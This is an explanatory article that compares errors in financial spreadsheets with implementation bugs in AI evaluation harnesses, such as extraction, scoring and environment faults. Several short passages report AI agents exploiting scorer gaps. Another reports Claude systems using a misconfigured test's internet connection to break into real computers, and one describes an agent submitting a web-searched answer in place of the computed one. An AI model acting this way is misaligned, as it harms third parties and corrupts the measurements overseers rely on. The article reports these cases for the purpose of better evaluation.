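# Spreadsheet and implementation errors in financial models as a precedent for bugs in AI evaluation code

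## Financial models, evaluation harnesses and the errors they share

A financial model is a calculation that turns data and assumptions into a financial figure, such as next year's profit or the price of a bond. Businesses of every size build them, very often in spreadsheets and sometimes in program code, and people who never look at the formulas set budgets, lend and invest based on the results. Similarly, an evaluation harness is software that runs an AI system (a language model, or an agent that uses one) through a set of tasks, scores the output and reports a number. People also act on these numbers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists deployment and safety decisions among the things that depend on such measurements.

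Financial models and evaluation harnesses both contain errors. Finance has roughly thirty years of documented errors, along with measured error rates and remedies that people have tried. Evaluation code has a much shorter record. Whether someone checking a harness should borrow from finance depends on how similar the underlying calculations are.

### A total that stops one row short

Accountants and regulators do not agree on what counts as a financial model. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), defines one as "a time-based set of financial calculations within a spreadsheet workbook" meant to produce a forecast. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) limits the word "model" to complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic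 in spreadsheets. Simple arithmetic can go wrong too, so here a financial model means any calculation, in a spreadsheet or in code, that ends in a financial figure. The British government guide *Principles of QA for analysis* lists the usual parts of a model as inputs (data and assumptions), processing and outputs.

Here is a very small one, for a landlord who wants to forecast next year's rent from four flats.

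| Part | What the spreadsheet contains |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Monthly rents in cells B2 to B5: 900, 1,100, 950 and 1,050 |
| Formulas | Each rent times 12 in cells C2 to C5; below them, in C6, the total: =SUM(C2:C4) |
| Output | C6 shows 35,400 |

The four flats will actually bring in 48,000. The landlord had three when she built the sheet. When she bought the fourth, she inserted a row just above the total and copied the formula down, but the SUM still added only C2 to C4, so the total left out the new flat.

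Hurst (2025), in *Excel, what's occurrin' 3*, shows the same slip with a partnership's profits. Someone adds two partners to a list of two, and the total for four shares of 21 appears as 42 instead of 84. The range did not expand because the new rows went below it rather than inside it. Excel has a checking rule that puts a small green triangle on a formula that omits neighbouring cells. But Hurst found that the triangle appears when the omitted cells hold typed numbers and not when they hold formulas, as C5 does here. Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* states that the rules do not guarantee an error-free worksheet. The landlord therefore gets 35,400 and no warning. She might notice that a quarter of her income is missing, but a bank that receives only the total could not.

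Because of errors like this one, researchers at two British universities founded the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) with the tax authority HM Customs & Excise in March 1999 (Chadwick, 2007, *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!*). The group keeps a public list of spreadsheet "horror stories", from which Thorne and Collins (2026, *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*) drew a corpus of 121 incidents.

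### One question through a harness

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers or tests and a rule for scoring. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, distinguishes the benchmark, which defines what to measure, from the harness, which does the measuring. One widely used harness is Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect describes an evaluation as a dataset, a solver that produces an answer for each item, and a scorer that grades the answers. The solver can be a single call to the AI system or an agent with a scaffold, the software that gives an AI system tools and instructions while it works. The scorer decides whether an output passes by comparing text, running a test suite, or asking another AI system to judge.

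MGSM is a maths benchmark of 250 grade-school problems, each in English and ten translations. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven AI systems on it, using the prompts and answer-reading code from a popular page on Kaggle, a site for sharing data-science code. Suppose the problem is in French and the right answer is two thousand.

1. The harness wraps the problem in a French prompt, which asks for the reasoning first and then, on the last line, the word "Réponse:" and a whole number.
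2. The AI system reasons correctly and finishes with "Réponse: 2.000". The dot is a French way of marking thousands.
3. Extraction code discards everything up to "Réponse", deletes any commas and keeps the last number it finds. It treats a dot as a decimal point and strips the zeros that follow, so 2.000 becomes 2.
4. The scorer compares 2 with the reference answer, 2000, and records a fail.
5. The harness averages 250 passes and fails. This question has just cost the AI system 0.4 of a percentage point.
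6. Someone publishes the average.

If the problem had been in English, the AI system would have written 2,000, the code would have deleted the comma, and the answer would have passed. In French, the harness scored a correct output as wrong, which is a false fail. (A false pass is a wrong output scored as correct.) No step crashed, and steps 4 to 6 correctly processed the number they received.

GPT-5 scored 80.0 on the French questions with the Kaggle code and 90.0 once the code could read French numbers, a difference of 25 questions. Its English score was 97.6 either way. Although the AI systems were scored with the same code, the error affected them unequally because it depended on how each one wrote its numbers. DeepSeek R1 scored 90.8 in French both before and after the repair, so its lead over GPT-5 fell from almost eleven points to less than one.

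The repair also relies on assumptions. It takes the last number anywhere in the response and treats two zeros after a dot or comma as the cents in a price. Peter and his co-workers warn that anyone who applies the repair to a new task should revise it.

### Which faults are implementation errors

Bad extraction was only part of what was wrong with those French scores. Some of the translated questions did not ask what the English ones asked. In one German version, a question about how many girls are *not* in the scouts had lost its "not", so an AI system that answered the German correctly would fail. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions as well, and because they scored every combination, the two faults come apart:

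| GPT-5 on the French questions | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original extraction code | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Repaired extraction code | 90.0 | 98.4 |

The mistranslations are wrong data. The misread number is an implementation error, which is a mistake in carrying out a calculation. A score can also mislead when the data and code are correct, because someone chose poorly what to measure. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that appeared to test whether coding agents can solve differential equations. The three strongest AI systems wrote real solvers, but the task did not require one, so their scores were not evidence of that skill. The choice to average scores can mislead too. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, imagine an AI system that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for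 coherence. The mean of 0.79 hides the weak factuality even when the code calculates it correctly.

The landlord could have made any of these mistakes. Assuming that no flat will ever stand empty is a poor choice of what to calculate, typing 1,500 for 1,050 is a data error, and the SUM that covers too few cells is an implementation error. The subject here is implementation errors, which have a practical advantage for a checker because two people who disagree about what an evaluation should measure can still agree that its code does not match its description.

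In practice these categories overlap, most of all where a benchmark's tests are both data and code, as in SWE-bench and its successors, the usual benchmarks for coding agents. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains that each task gives the agent a code repository and a description of a problem, and the harness then grades the agent's code change by running tests that the agent never sees. Those tests come with the dataset, as reference answers do in a maths benchmark, but they are also programs and can have bugs. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI found in a task named pylint-4551. The task is to make type hints appear in diagrams, but the tests import a helper function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Whoever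 maintains the harness may well call that bad data, while to the person who wrote the test it is a bug.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems, 35.5% of which had tests that required a particular implementation and so rejected working patches. OpenAI had picked problems that o3 did not reliably solve, so the share among all 500 problems in the benchmark could be far lower.

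A second blurred case concerns what the code divides by. In an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one AI system gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Its score is 100% if the harness divides by readable answers and 0.2% if it divides by all questions. If the benchmark's documentation defines the score as a share of all questions, the 100% is an implementation error. If the documentation doesn't define the denominator, the 100% results from a choice that perhaps nobody noticed making. A checker needs a written definition of the score before calling the code wrong, and often has to start by getting someone to write one.

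### Why the comparison is plausible

AI evaluation can learn from finance because a financial spreadsheet and an evaluation harness are both chains of small steps, each so simple that checking it seems unnecessary. An error in one step carries through to later steps, seldom stops the program, and produces a final number that looks as believable as the right one. Zhao and colleagues note that faults in a harness can show up as small shifts in a score, whereas ordinary software tests would report a failure.

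Gilda and Gilda found an extreme case in their own harness, which recorded every failed script as a success. One part of the harness was written in Python and another in Go, and a default value on one side masked the verdict computed on the other. Unit tests, integration tests and looking at the output all missed the error, so they had to go through the database record by record.

A wrong score is also easy to explain away, which may matter more than whether it falls in a sensible range. The French results looked like evidence that AI systems reason less well in French. While building the suite behind *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, its developers found 28 defects in their own checking apparatus, and had at first blamed the AI system for all but one. Low scores on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, could be mistaken for a limit of current AI until *SciCode-Verified*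 (2026) traced much of the shortfall to the benchmark's design and defects. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, reports conflicting rankings of two models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A pattern-matching extractor put Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, human graders put them the other way round, and neither order would have looked suspicious.

Some errors are obvious. Most people would double-check a perfect score from a system that answered only two questions in a thousand. The worrying errors are those that change a score by a few points or produce a result the reader already expected.

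### Four differences that could break it

Size is the most obvious difference. The landlord's sheet has five formulas, which she can read in a minute. Gilda and Gilda's harness for comparing agents on one family of research tasks ran to 3,700 lines. Harnesses also depend on outside datasets, AI services and judges, any of which can change while the harness's own code stays the same. Some financial models are enormous too, so the difference in size is one of degree, but a remedy that relies on a person inspecting every formula may not work for a large codebase.

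A harness may score thousands of outputs that nobody reads, and one bad line in the scorer affects all of them. If the scorer is itself an AI system, there is no formula to inspect. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 programming problems, with an AI judge that reads code without running it. In the repeat, two specially trained versions of a small AI system wrote invalid Python on 63% to 67% of attempts, yet the judge's score for one of them fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. That score counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts passes, which may partly explain why it fell so little. But Fetanat also found invalid answers that the judge had accepted, so the lenient rule cannot be the whole explanation.

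The landlord's sheet gives 35,400 every time she recalculates it, but an AI system can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. OpenAI needed 64 runs per problem to decide which ones o3 did not consistently solve. When two runs of a harness disagree, the cause may be chance or a change in the code, and simply rerunning it will not show which. Inspect logs every evaluation, so a checker can apply a corrected scorer to the stored outputs, much as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* regrades existing patches without running any agent again. Calculations from stored outputs are as repeatable as a spreadsheet's, unless an AI system does the scoring.

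The last difference is that the system being tested may find a mistake in the evaluation and use it, which has no real counterpart in the landlord's sheet. An agent under test often has a command line and can explore its environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the research group, which runs the benchmark itself, cuts off network access and deletes the part of each repository's history that comes after the original problem report, because that part contains the human solution. People in finance have falsified spreadsheets too, including some on EuSpRIG's list, but they manipulated the calculation from outside. When the agent itself can look for mistakes, a gap in the scorer that ordinary outputs would hardly ever hit by accident can still decide the score.

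## How errors in financial models reached decisions

A wrong total in a spreadsheet does harm only when someone acts on it, as when a bank refuses the landlord a loan because of her 35,400. The fullest record of how a wrong figure led to a decision comes from JPMorgan, because the bank investigated its own trading losses of 2012 and the US Senate then published the emails.

### JPMorgan's halved volatility

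Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a set level of confidence. If the one-day figure is $70 million at 99% confidence, the owner expects to lose more than $70 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks use value-at-risk to limit what their traders may hold, and it also affects how much capital they keep against losses. *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* (Croll, 2009) includes a 2005 email in which a British regulator put that capital at 10 to 20 times daily value-at-risk.

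JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's own money, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The office asked a mathematician in London to develop a new value-at-risk calculation for this portfolio. The calculation used a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, notes that the bank relied on limits calculated this way to oversee the trading desk.

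One step measured how far a market rate had moved. It was meant to take the difference between the new rate and the old one and divide by their average, but the formula divided by their sum. Here is what that does when a rate rises from 100 to 110:

| | Difference | Divided by | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 10 | 105 (the average) | 9.5% |
| As built | 10 | 210 (the sum) | 4.8% |

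The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every change. Volatility measures how widely these changes vary, usually by their standard deviation, so it was halved too. For example, daily changes of -4%, 0% and 4% would become -2%, 0% and 2%. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the report of the bank's task force, which wrote that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two" and lowered value-at-risk.

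The simplest textbook version of value-at-risk multiplies volatility by a constant. For a $1 million holding with a daily volatility of 2%, the 99% value-at-risk is 2.33 × 2% × $1 million, or $46,600, if changes in value follow a normal distribution. If the volatility is 1%, it is $23,300. A trader with a $40,000 limit would be over it at 2% volatility but could buy about $700,000 more of the holding at 1%.

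JPMorgan's portfolio was far more complicated, and its real figures do not isolate the error's effect. An internal email, an exhibit in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), estimated that the new method would lower the Chief Investment Office's total value-at-risk for 26 January 2012 from more than $115 million to about $76 million. JPMorgan published a value-at-risk of $67 million for the first quarter. Once the size of the losses was clear, it returned to the old method and restated the figure as $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported.

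Although 67 is about half of 129, the evidence doesn't show that the wrong divisor caused the whole gap. Both comparisons are between the old method and the new one with all its faults, so they combine the effects of the intended change of method, the formula error and a separate flaw in the prices. For parts of the portfolio that seldom traded, the spreadsheets used the same price day after day, which also made those holdings look less volatile than they were. Isolating the effect of the wrong divisor would require rerunning the new method on the same positions with only that formula corrected. GlobalCapital noted that JPMorgan had not yet explained precisely how the two methods differed.

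For the first quarter of 2011, both methods gave $60 million, probably because the portfolio was still small. A summary of positions among the Senate exhibits shows $4 billion at the start of 2011, $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by 30 March 2012. If the portfolio's size does explain the match, anyone who had tested the new spreadsheets on data from early 2011 would have seen them agree with the old method despite the faulty formula.

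The people who asked for the new method had a reason to want a lower value-at-risk figure, because in January 2012 the credit portfolio was pushing JPMorgan over its firm-wide limit. That month, someone told a colleague by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Another email gave the following Monday as the expected date of final approval, after which "limit issues" should cease.

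JPMorgan's internal Model Review Group examined the spreadsheets before the bank used them. According to Kwak, the group objected to the manual copying and the unchanging prices but approved the calculation, and said the office should automate it and fix the pricing. When the group reviewed the calculation again after the losses, it found that nobody had automated it, and that it contained the wrong divisor and several other errors. The original review had identified weaknesses in the design and the working routine but missed the wrong divisor, an implementation error that anyone could have seen by comparing one formula with its intended definition.

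A correct formula might not have prevented the losses, which eventually ran to billions of dollars. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations charted the portfolio's breaches of its risk limits and filed other exhibits under headings about hiding losses and disregarding limits. People who overrode other limits could have overridden this one. The spreadsheet can still be called harmful in a narrower sense, because the old method was producing a warning in January and the new one, with its errors, removed it.

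### A missing minus sign and misaligned bids

Two older cases involve no specialist mathematics. In the first, reported in the press in January 1995, a tax accountant at Fidelity was estimating the year's dividend for its Magellan fund and left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, so the estimate was off by $2.6 billion. The fund had already promised the dividend and had to write to its shareholders to withdraw it.

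In 2003 a trader at the energy company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake that misaligned the company's bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, and the mistake cost TransAlta $24 million. Misalignment is hard to spot from the numbers alone. When a column of prices slips one row against the column next to it, each price is still one that somebody intended, and the total stays the same unless a price has dropped off the end.

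Fidelity's $2.6 billion error was larger than TransAlta's but did less damage, because Fidelity could still cancel the dividend. The known consequence was an embarrassing letter. TransAlta had no similar chance to stop the decision after the error, because it made the decision by sending the spreadsheet's numbers to the market.

### What 121 public failures show

Thorne and Collins, who retell both of these cases, looked for patterns across the whole EuSpRIG archive. They started with 101 catalogued cases from 1995 to early 2024 and added 28 in a structured expansion that mainly covered the period since. They then removed duplicates, cases where nobody could confirm that a spreadsheet was involved, and a few oddities such as a Babylonian clay tablet with copying errors, which left 121 incidents. They used ChatGPT to make a first rough grouping, then reviewed the cases one by one, moving those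 in the wrong group and refining the definitions until they had twelve categories. Each incident belongs to exactly one category.

| Category | What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | Wrong formula, cell reference or reasoning | 35 |
| Data entry | Someone typed or transcribed a wrong value | 19 |
| Data handling | Pasting, sorting, merging or transferring data introduced an error | 17 |
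| Hidden or embedded data | A shared file contained sensitive data out of sight | 12 |
| Governance and overdependence | Nobody controlled versions or changes, or too much rested on the spreadsheet | 10 |
| Capacity, format and conversion | The software cut off data or silently changed its format | 6 |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone used the spreadsheet to fabricate or conceal | 6 |
| Design and usability | A confusing layout misled its users | 5 |
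| Unclassified | The public reports name no mechanism | 5 |
| Disclosure and sharing | Someone sent or published the wrong file | 3 |
| Broken links | A link between sheets or files failed or pointed to the wrong place | 2 |
| Security exploitation | An attacker used a spreadsheet to get in | 1 |

Formula, entry and handling errors make up 71 of the 121 errors and occur in every period from 1995 to 2026. JPMorgan made a formula error, Fidelity an entry error and TransAlta a handling error. The formula errors also include the averaging range that left five countries out of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on government debt, and the entry errors include a mistyped date that cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million.

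Putting each incident in a single category takes some judgement. JPMorgan's could have gone under data handling, because of the manual copying, or under governance, because nobody made the repairs. AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that paid $242 million to settle a case about its code, is under governance rather than formula errors. The paper does not report how often a second reader would have chosen the same category. Some of its counts are also inconsistent. The text sets aside ten of 129 cases, which would leave 119, but the twelve counts in the table add up to 121. The text also mentions three unclassified cases, while the table has five.

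Thorne and Collins count 32 incidents that may have involved no wrong calculation, including those in the categories of hidden data, disclosure, governance, capacity and security. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet in which one tab listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. Recalculating every cell would not have revealed the problem.

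Capacity errors fit this description less well. In 2020, about 16,000 Covid test results in the UK went missing for a week because of a spreadsheet's size limit. Every formula may have been correct, but any count based on the remaining results was too low. An evaluation harness that drops the end of a long dataset without an error message would produce the same kind of wrong number.

Thorne and Collins conclude that whether a spreadsheet error becomes a disaster depends on the decision the spreadsheet serves, and rarely on the size of the error. The spreadsheets in the following three cases were fairly ordinary, but important decisions depended on them. In the 2024 British general election, a spreadsheet fault in Putney led officials to announce a total that was 6,558 votes short. In 2023, a scoring workbook wrongly rated every trainee anaesthetist in Wales "unappointable". In Gallatin County,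 Montana, an undetected error caused taxpayers to overpay by $8.5 million, and the correction forced cuts to a fire department's budget.

The paper's most direct comparison is between Conviviality, a British drinks group whose £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to its collapse in 2018, and Snyder County in Pennsylvania, where a similar kind of error led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. Conviviality was already fragile and the county was not, but Conviviality's error was also many times larger, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of circumstances. Fidelity and TransAlta make a better comparison because the larger error cost less.

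If the conclusion is right, the amount of checking should depend on how the code's results are used, not on how long the code is. A forty-line script used to decide whether a company may release an AI system needs more checking than a large harness that produces a ranking nobody relies on.

The corpus has a strong selection bias, which its compilers acknowledge. It contains incidents that somebody noticed, traced to a spreadsheet and reported, usually because the consequences were serious. It omits errors that a colleague caught before publication and errors that nobody has found. The 71 in 121 is therefore a share of news stories, and it does not measure what share of all spreadsheet errors are of these kinds or how many spreadsheets contain one.

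The same bias limits the finding about harm. Testing that finding properly would require comparable errors from spreadsheets of high and low importance, including the many errors that had no effect. Trends over time are doubtful too. Cases of hidden data rose from one before 2010 to eight in 2020–26, but the recent years benefited from the structured expansion, and organisations may now report data leaks more often. The archive is much better evidence of how people missed particular errors.

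### Signs of the same failure in an evaluation

Errors like these seldom stop the calculation, so they can last for years. A design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh contained a ventilation error for eight years before the consequences appeared, and the remedial work cost £16 million. Someone checking an evaluation harness can therefore look at what each step does with an item it cannot process. If the step scores the item as zero or drops it from the count, a fault can remain for as long as the code is in use.

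A wrong result can look more normal than the right one. JPMorgan's reported figure of $67 million was close to the $60 million of a year earlier, whereas the correct figure of $129 million was more than double, and somebody would have had to explain the increase. But the positions had grown from $4 billion to $157 billion over the same period, so somebody should have questioned why the figure had barely changed. An unchanged benchmark score deserves the same scrutiny when a developer has substantially changed the AI system.

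Kwak argues that if the formula had doubled volatility instead of halving it, the Chief Investment Office could not have placed such large bets, and its specialists would have searched the spreadsheets for the cause. No one was looking for errors that let traders take more risk. He concludes that banks probably underestimate value-at-risk systematically, by an unknown amount.

The bias can arise even if nobody cheats and mistakes are as common in one direction as in the other. For example, a model might contain ten errors of equal size, five that raise value-at-risk and five that lower it. If the staff find four of the unwelcome errors but only one of the welcome ones, one unwelcome error and four welcome ones remain.

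Kwak's argument is about incentives and isn't supported by a count of errors, and some cases don't fit it. The regulator's email in Croll mentions a spreadsheet failure that led a firm to mismanage its risk for a significant period, though by luck the failure reduced that risk. Errors on the cautious side can evidently last too. A shifted row in an Excel file led the state of California to send Sutter County about $105 million for education in 2026, when it owed the county only $25 million. The county noticed the error and returned the excess. People do sometimes catch welcome errors, then, but Kwak's argument is still a good reason to check welcome results first.

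In an AI evaluation, the score a developer hopes for depends on the test. On a coding benchmark it is usually a high score, so false passes are more likely to go uncorrected, and a checker should read a sample of the outputs that passed. On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer hopes for a low score. A scorer that fails correct outputs falsely reassures the developer, so the checker should sample the outputs that failed.

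Sutter County could recognise its windfall because it knew independently what it was owed. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com had no such check when it sent a customer A$10.5 million instead of a small refund. An account number had been entered in the amount field, and nobody noticed for seven months.

A second figure does not expose an error if people explain the difference away. In January 2012 JPMorgan had two value-at-risk figures for the same day, one above $115 million and one near $76 million, and the staff who wanted the new method took the difference as the improvement they had asked for. The difference alone could not show whether the new method was better or broken, and a team that replaces its scorer and sees the results rise is in much the same position. Checking the formula by hand on one pair of rates could have exposed JPMorgan's error. A move from 100 to 110 should have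 come out as 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8%.

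## Where errors enter an AI evaluation, from the prompt to the published score

JPMorgan's wrong divisor was in a single formula, but errors in an evaluation harness can arise in many more places. Zhao and colleagues collected the problems that users had reported with the 57 harnesses they studied and sorted them by where in the evaluation each one arose.

### What users of 57 harnesses reported

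All 57 are open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users can open an "issue" to report a bug, request a feature or ask a question. Zhao and colleagues downloaded 19,638 issues, the latest from January 2026. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand, then adjusted an AI classifier to agree with their labels and used it on the rest. The team kept the 16,560 issues that concerned running an evaluation and assigned each one a stage and a root cause.

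| Stage | What happens | Main causes of issues in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Someone installs the harness and sets up access to data and services | Outside software that changed or broke (20.1%), missing features (17.6%) |
| Specification | The harness loads the AI system, the questions, the reference answers and any AI judge | Missing features (32.8%), poor documentation (27.1%) |
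| Execution | The AI system works on the questions | No cause above 25% |
| Assessment | The harness scores each output and combines the scores | Algorithmic errors (25.9%), missing validation (22.5%) |
| Reporting | The harness presents the results | Missing features and poor documentation (59.5% together) |

Across all five stages, the most common causes are missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing validation (17.2%), where the code accepts an input, output or state it should have rejected. Algorithmic errors, where the code runs but gives a wrong result, make up only 8.3%, or roughly 1,370 issues. This share can't be compared with the share of formula errors in the EuSpRIG archive, where they are the largest group. The archive lists failures, while issue trackers also contain many feature requests, and a request for a new chart counts as much as a bug that corrupted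 every score.

The split by stage is more useful than the totals for someone worried about a wrong score. Assessment accounts for 54.3% of the algorithmic errors. Missing-validation issues are spread more evenly, with at least a tenth in every stage. The labels are somewhat rough, since the two people who labelled the sample initially agreed on the root cause only 78% of the time.

The 8.3% probably understates how often the code gives wrong results, because somebody has to notice a silent error before reporting it. One such error was in a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software and data. The library's function for "intersection over union", a measure of how well an AI system has outlined an object in an image, should divide the area shared by the outline and the object by the total area they cover together. The code left the wrongly marked pixels out of that total.

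If an object covers 100 pixels, for example, and the AI system marks 180, of which 80 are right, the object and the marked area together cover 200 pixels, so the score should be 80/200, or 0.40. The faulty code divided by 100 and gave 0.80. An AI system that marked the entire image would have scored a perfect 1. A user found the error by comparing the function with another implementation. In another case, the widely used harness LM Eval gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small AI system, near-perfect scores on every summarisation task in a benchmark. A user discovered the problem by comparing the scores with published results.

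Users notice a crash, and some will open an issue, but they will report a believable wrong score only if they have something to compare it with. Only 22.8% of harnesses quantify the uncertainty around a score, and 8.8% alert the user when a score drops between runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that without these features a whole class of defects never reaches the issue tracker. For instance, if a harness marks a failed call to an AI provider as a wrong answer, the user sees only a slightly lower score.

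Two parts of the same harness can also produce different scores without either one crashing. LM Eval can run an AI system through either of two software libraries. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with one and 0.070 with the other, because the two handled text and generation settings differently. Anyone who used only the second library would have seen a low score from a small AI system and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

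### The environment around the task

An evaluation can also go wrong without producing a wrong number. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. It had told its Claude systems that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the systems used that connection to break into real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the systems had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

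Checking the scores would not have prevented this, since the scorer may have worked perfectly. The nearest financial case is TransAlta's bids, which went straight to the market. An agent with a command line is also connected directly to the outside world unless something blocks it. Before the AI system starts work, a person checking such a test should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails, because the configuration file shows only what somebody intended.

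More often, a faulty environment lowers the AI system's score. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents on the same tasks. In one task, the agents had to run a classification program and report its accuracy measure. The harness had placed the work in a folder so deeply nested that its full path exceeded an operating system limit of 108 bytes, and the program crashed while loading data. Claude Opus 4.6 found the cause, changed one setting and calculated the right value, but the harness recorded a fail because the 45-minute time limit ran out before it collected the answer.

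In other runs of the same task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6, this time with a different scaffold, replaced the links. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. That answer deserved to fail, but GPT-5.4 would not have faced the problem if the links had worked. CORE-Bench is meant to test whether agents can cope with missing software and badly documented code. There is no reason for it to test whether they can repair the harness's own folders, but the score does not separate the two skills.

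### Reading the answer

In 2023 Hugging Face added a benchmark called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available AI systems. Its questions are each about a paragraph of text, and many require counting or sorting. Within three weeks the staff noticed that most systems were scoring below 10 out of 100. They expected systems with higher averages on four other benchmarks to score higher on DROP too, but when they plotted the scores, only a few systems followed that pattern.

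Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* reports that part of the problem was in the code that tidies an answer before the comparison. In one example, the correct answer was 10, and the AI system wrote 10 followed by two line breaks, "Passage:" and the start of another text.

1. The code splits the output at spaces and a few other marks. A line break is not one of them, so "10" and "Passage:" stay together as one piece.
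2. It converts each piece that is a number to decimal form. The reference answer 10 becomes 10.0, but the piece containing "Passage" is not a number, so it does not change.
3. A later step does separate words at line breaks, which leaves "10" on its own.
4. The scorer compares "10" with "10.0" as text and finds no match.

The AI system was writing about another passage because of a generation setting, which made the harness cut off the output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 therefore ended at 12, and no AI system got a decimal answer right. An answer of 10 contains no full stop, so an AI system that had picked up the format of the examples in its prompt kept writing, inventing the next passage until it finished a sentence.

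The extra words would have lowered the score even if the number had matched. DROP's main score is a form of F1, which combines precision (the share of the output's words found in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words found in the output). After tidying, the output in the example had seven different words, one of them the answer. A match would have given a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, so F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), would have been 0.25. Good AI systems that followed the prompt's format closely lost points for doing so.

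Hugging Face could fix the surplus text by cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and scoring them again, and the new DROP scores agreed well with the other benchmarks. But rescoring could not restore the ".25" that the AI system never got to write. Hugging Face estimated that fixing this would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time. Stored outputs are therefore a good safeguard against a faulty scorer only if the harness let the AI system finish its answer.

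The harness had followed DROP's official scoring code very closely, so comparing the two would have shown that they agreed, and there was no correct version to switch to. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the leaderboard's mathematics scores. The old scorer looked for the answer inside a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It then converted the answer to an algebraic expression and compared it with the reference. The scorer missed correct answers at every step. It found no answer when an AI system finished with "So it's 1/9" instead of the fixed sentence. It could not convert 100% because of the percent sign. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

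Hugging Face replaced the scorer with its own library, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 AI systems ever submitted on 1,324 difficult problems. On average, a system received credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The gains varied widely. DeepSeek's systems almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the answer in a box, a notation the old scorer could not read. Some systems rose by 200 places or more in the overall ranking. Under the faulty scorer, systems had lost credit because of how they wrote their answers, as happened with French numbers in the Kaggle code.

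Whether all of those lost points were implementation errors depends on what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The prompt included five worked examples that ended with the required sentence, so an AI system that left it out had failed to follow a pattern. Hugging Face treats penalizing this as a fault only if the aim is to measure mathematical ability. But failure to follow the pattern doesn't justify scoring 1/3 and 0.333333 differently.

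The new scorer also has faults. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a false fail, so nobody needs to judge individual cases. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites with its default settings and 53.8% with a setting for plain expressions. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the default settings, 93% of the wrong rejections involved spaces, line breaks or punctuation.

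These percentages do not measure how far off any published score is, because AI systems will not produce Xin's rewrites as often as Xin did. But they show that "scored with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description without the version and settings.

Xin also tested a scorer with the opposite error. It compared numbers with a tolerance of 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals but accepts any answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. The scorer did reject off-by-one answers for smaller references, so a developer who tested it only on small numbers would have found nothing wrong.

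### A better scaffold and a corrected scorer

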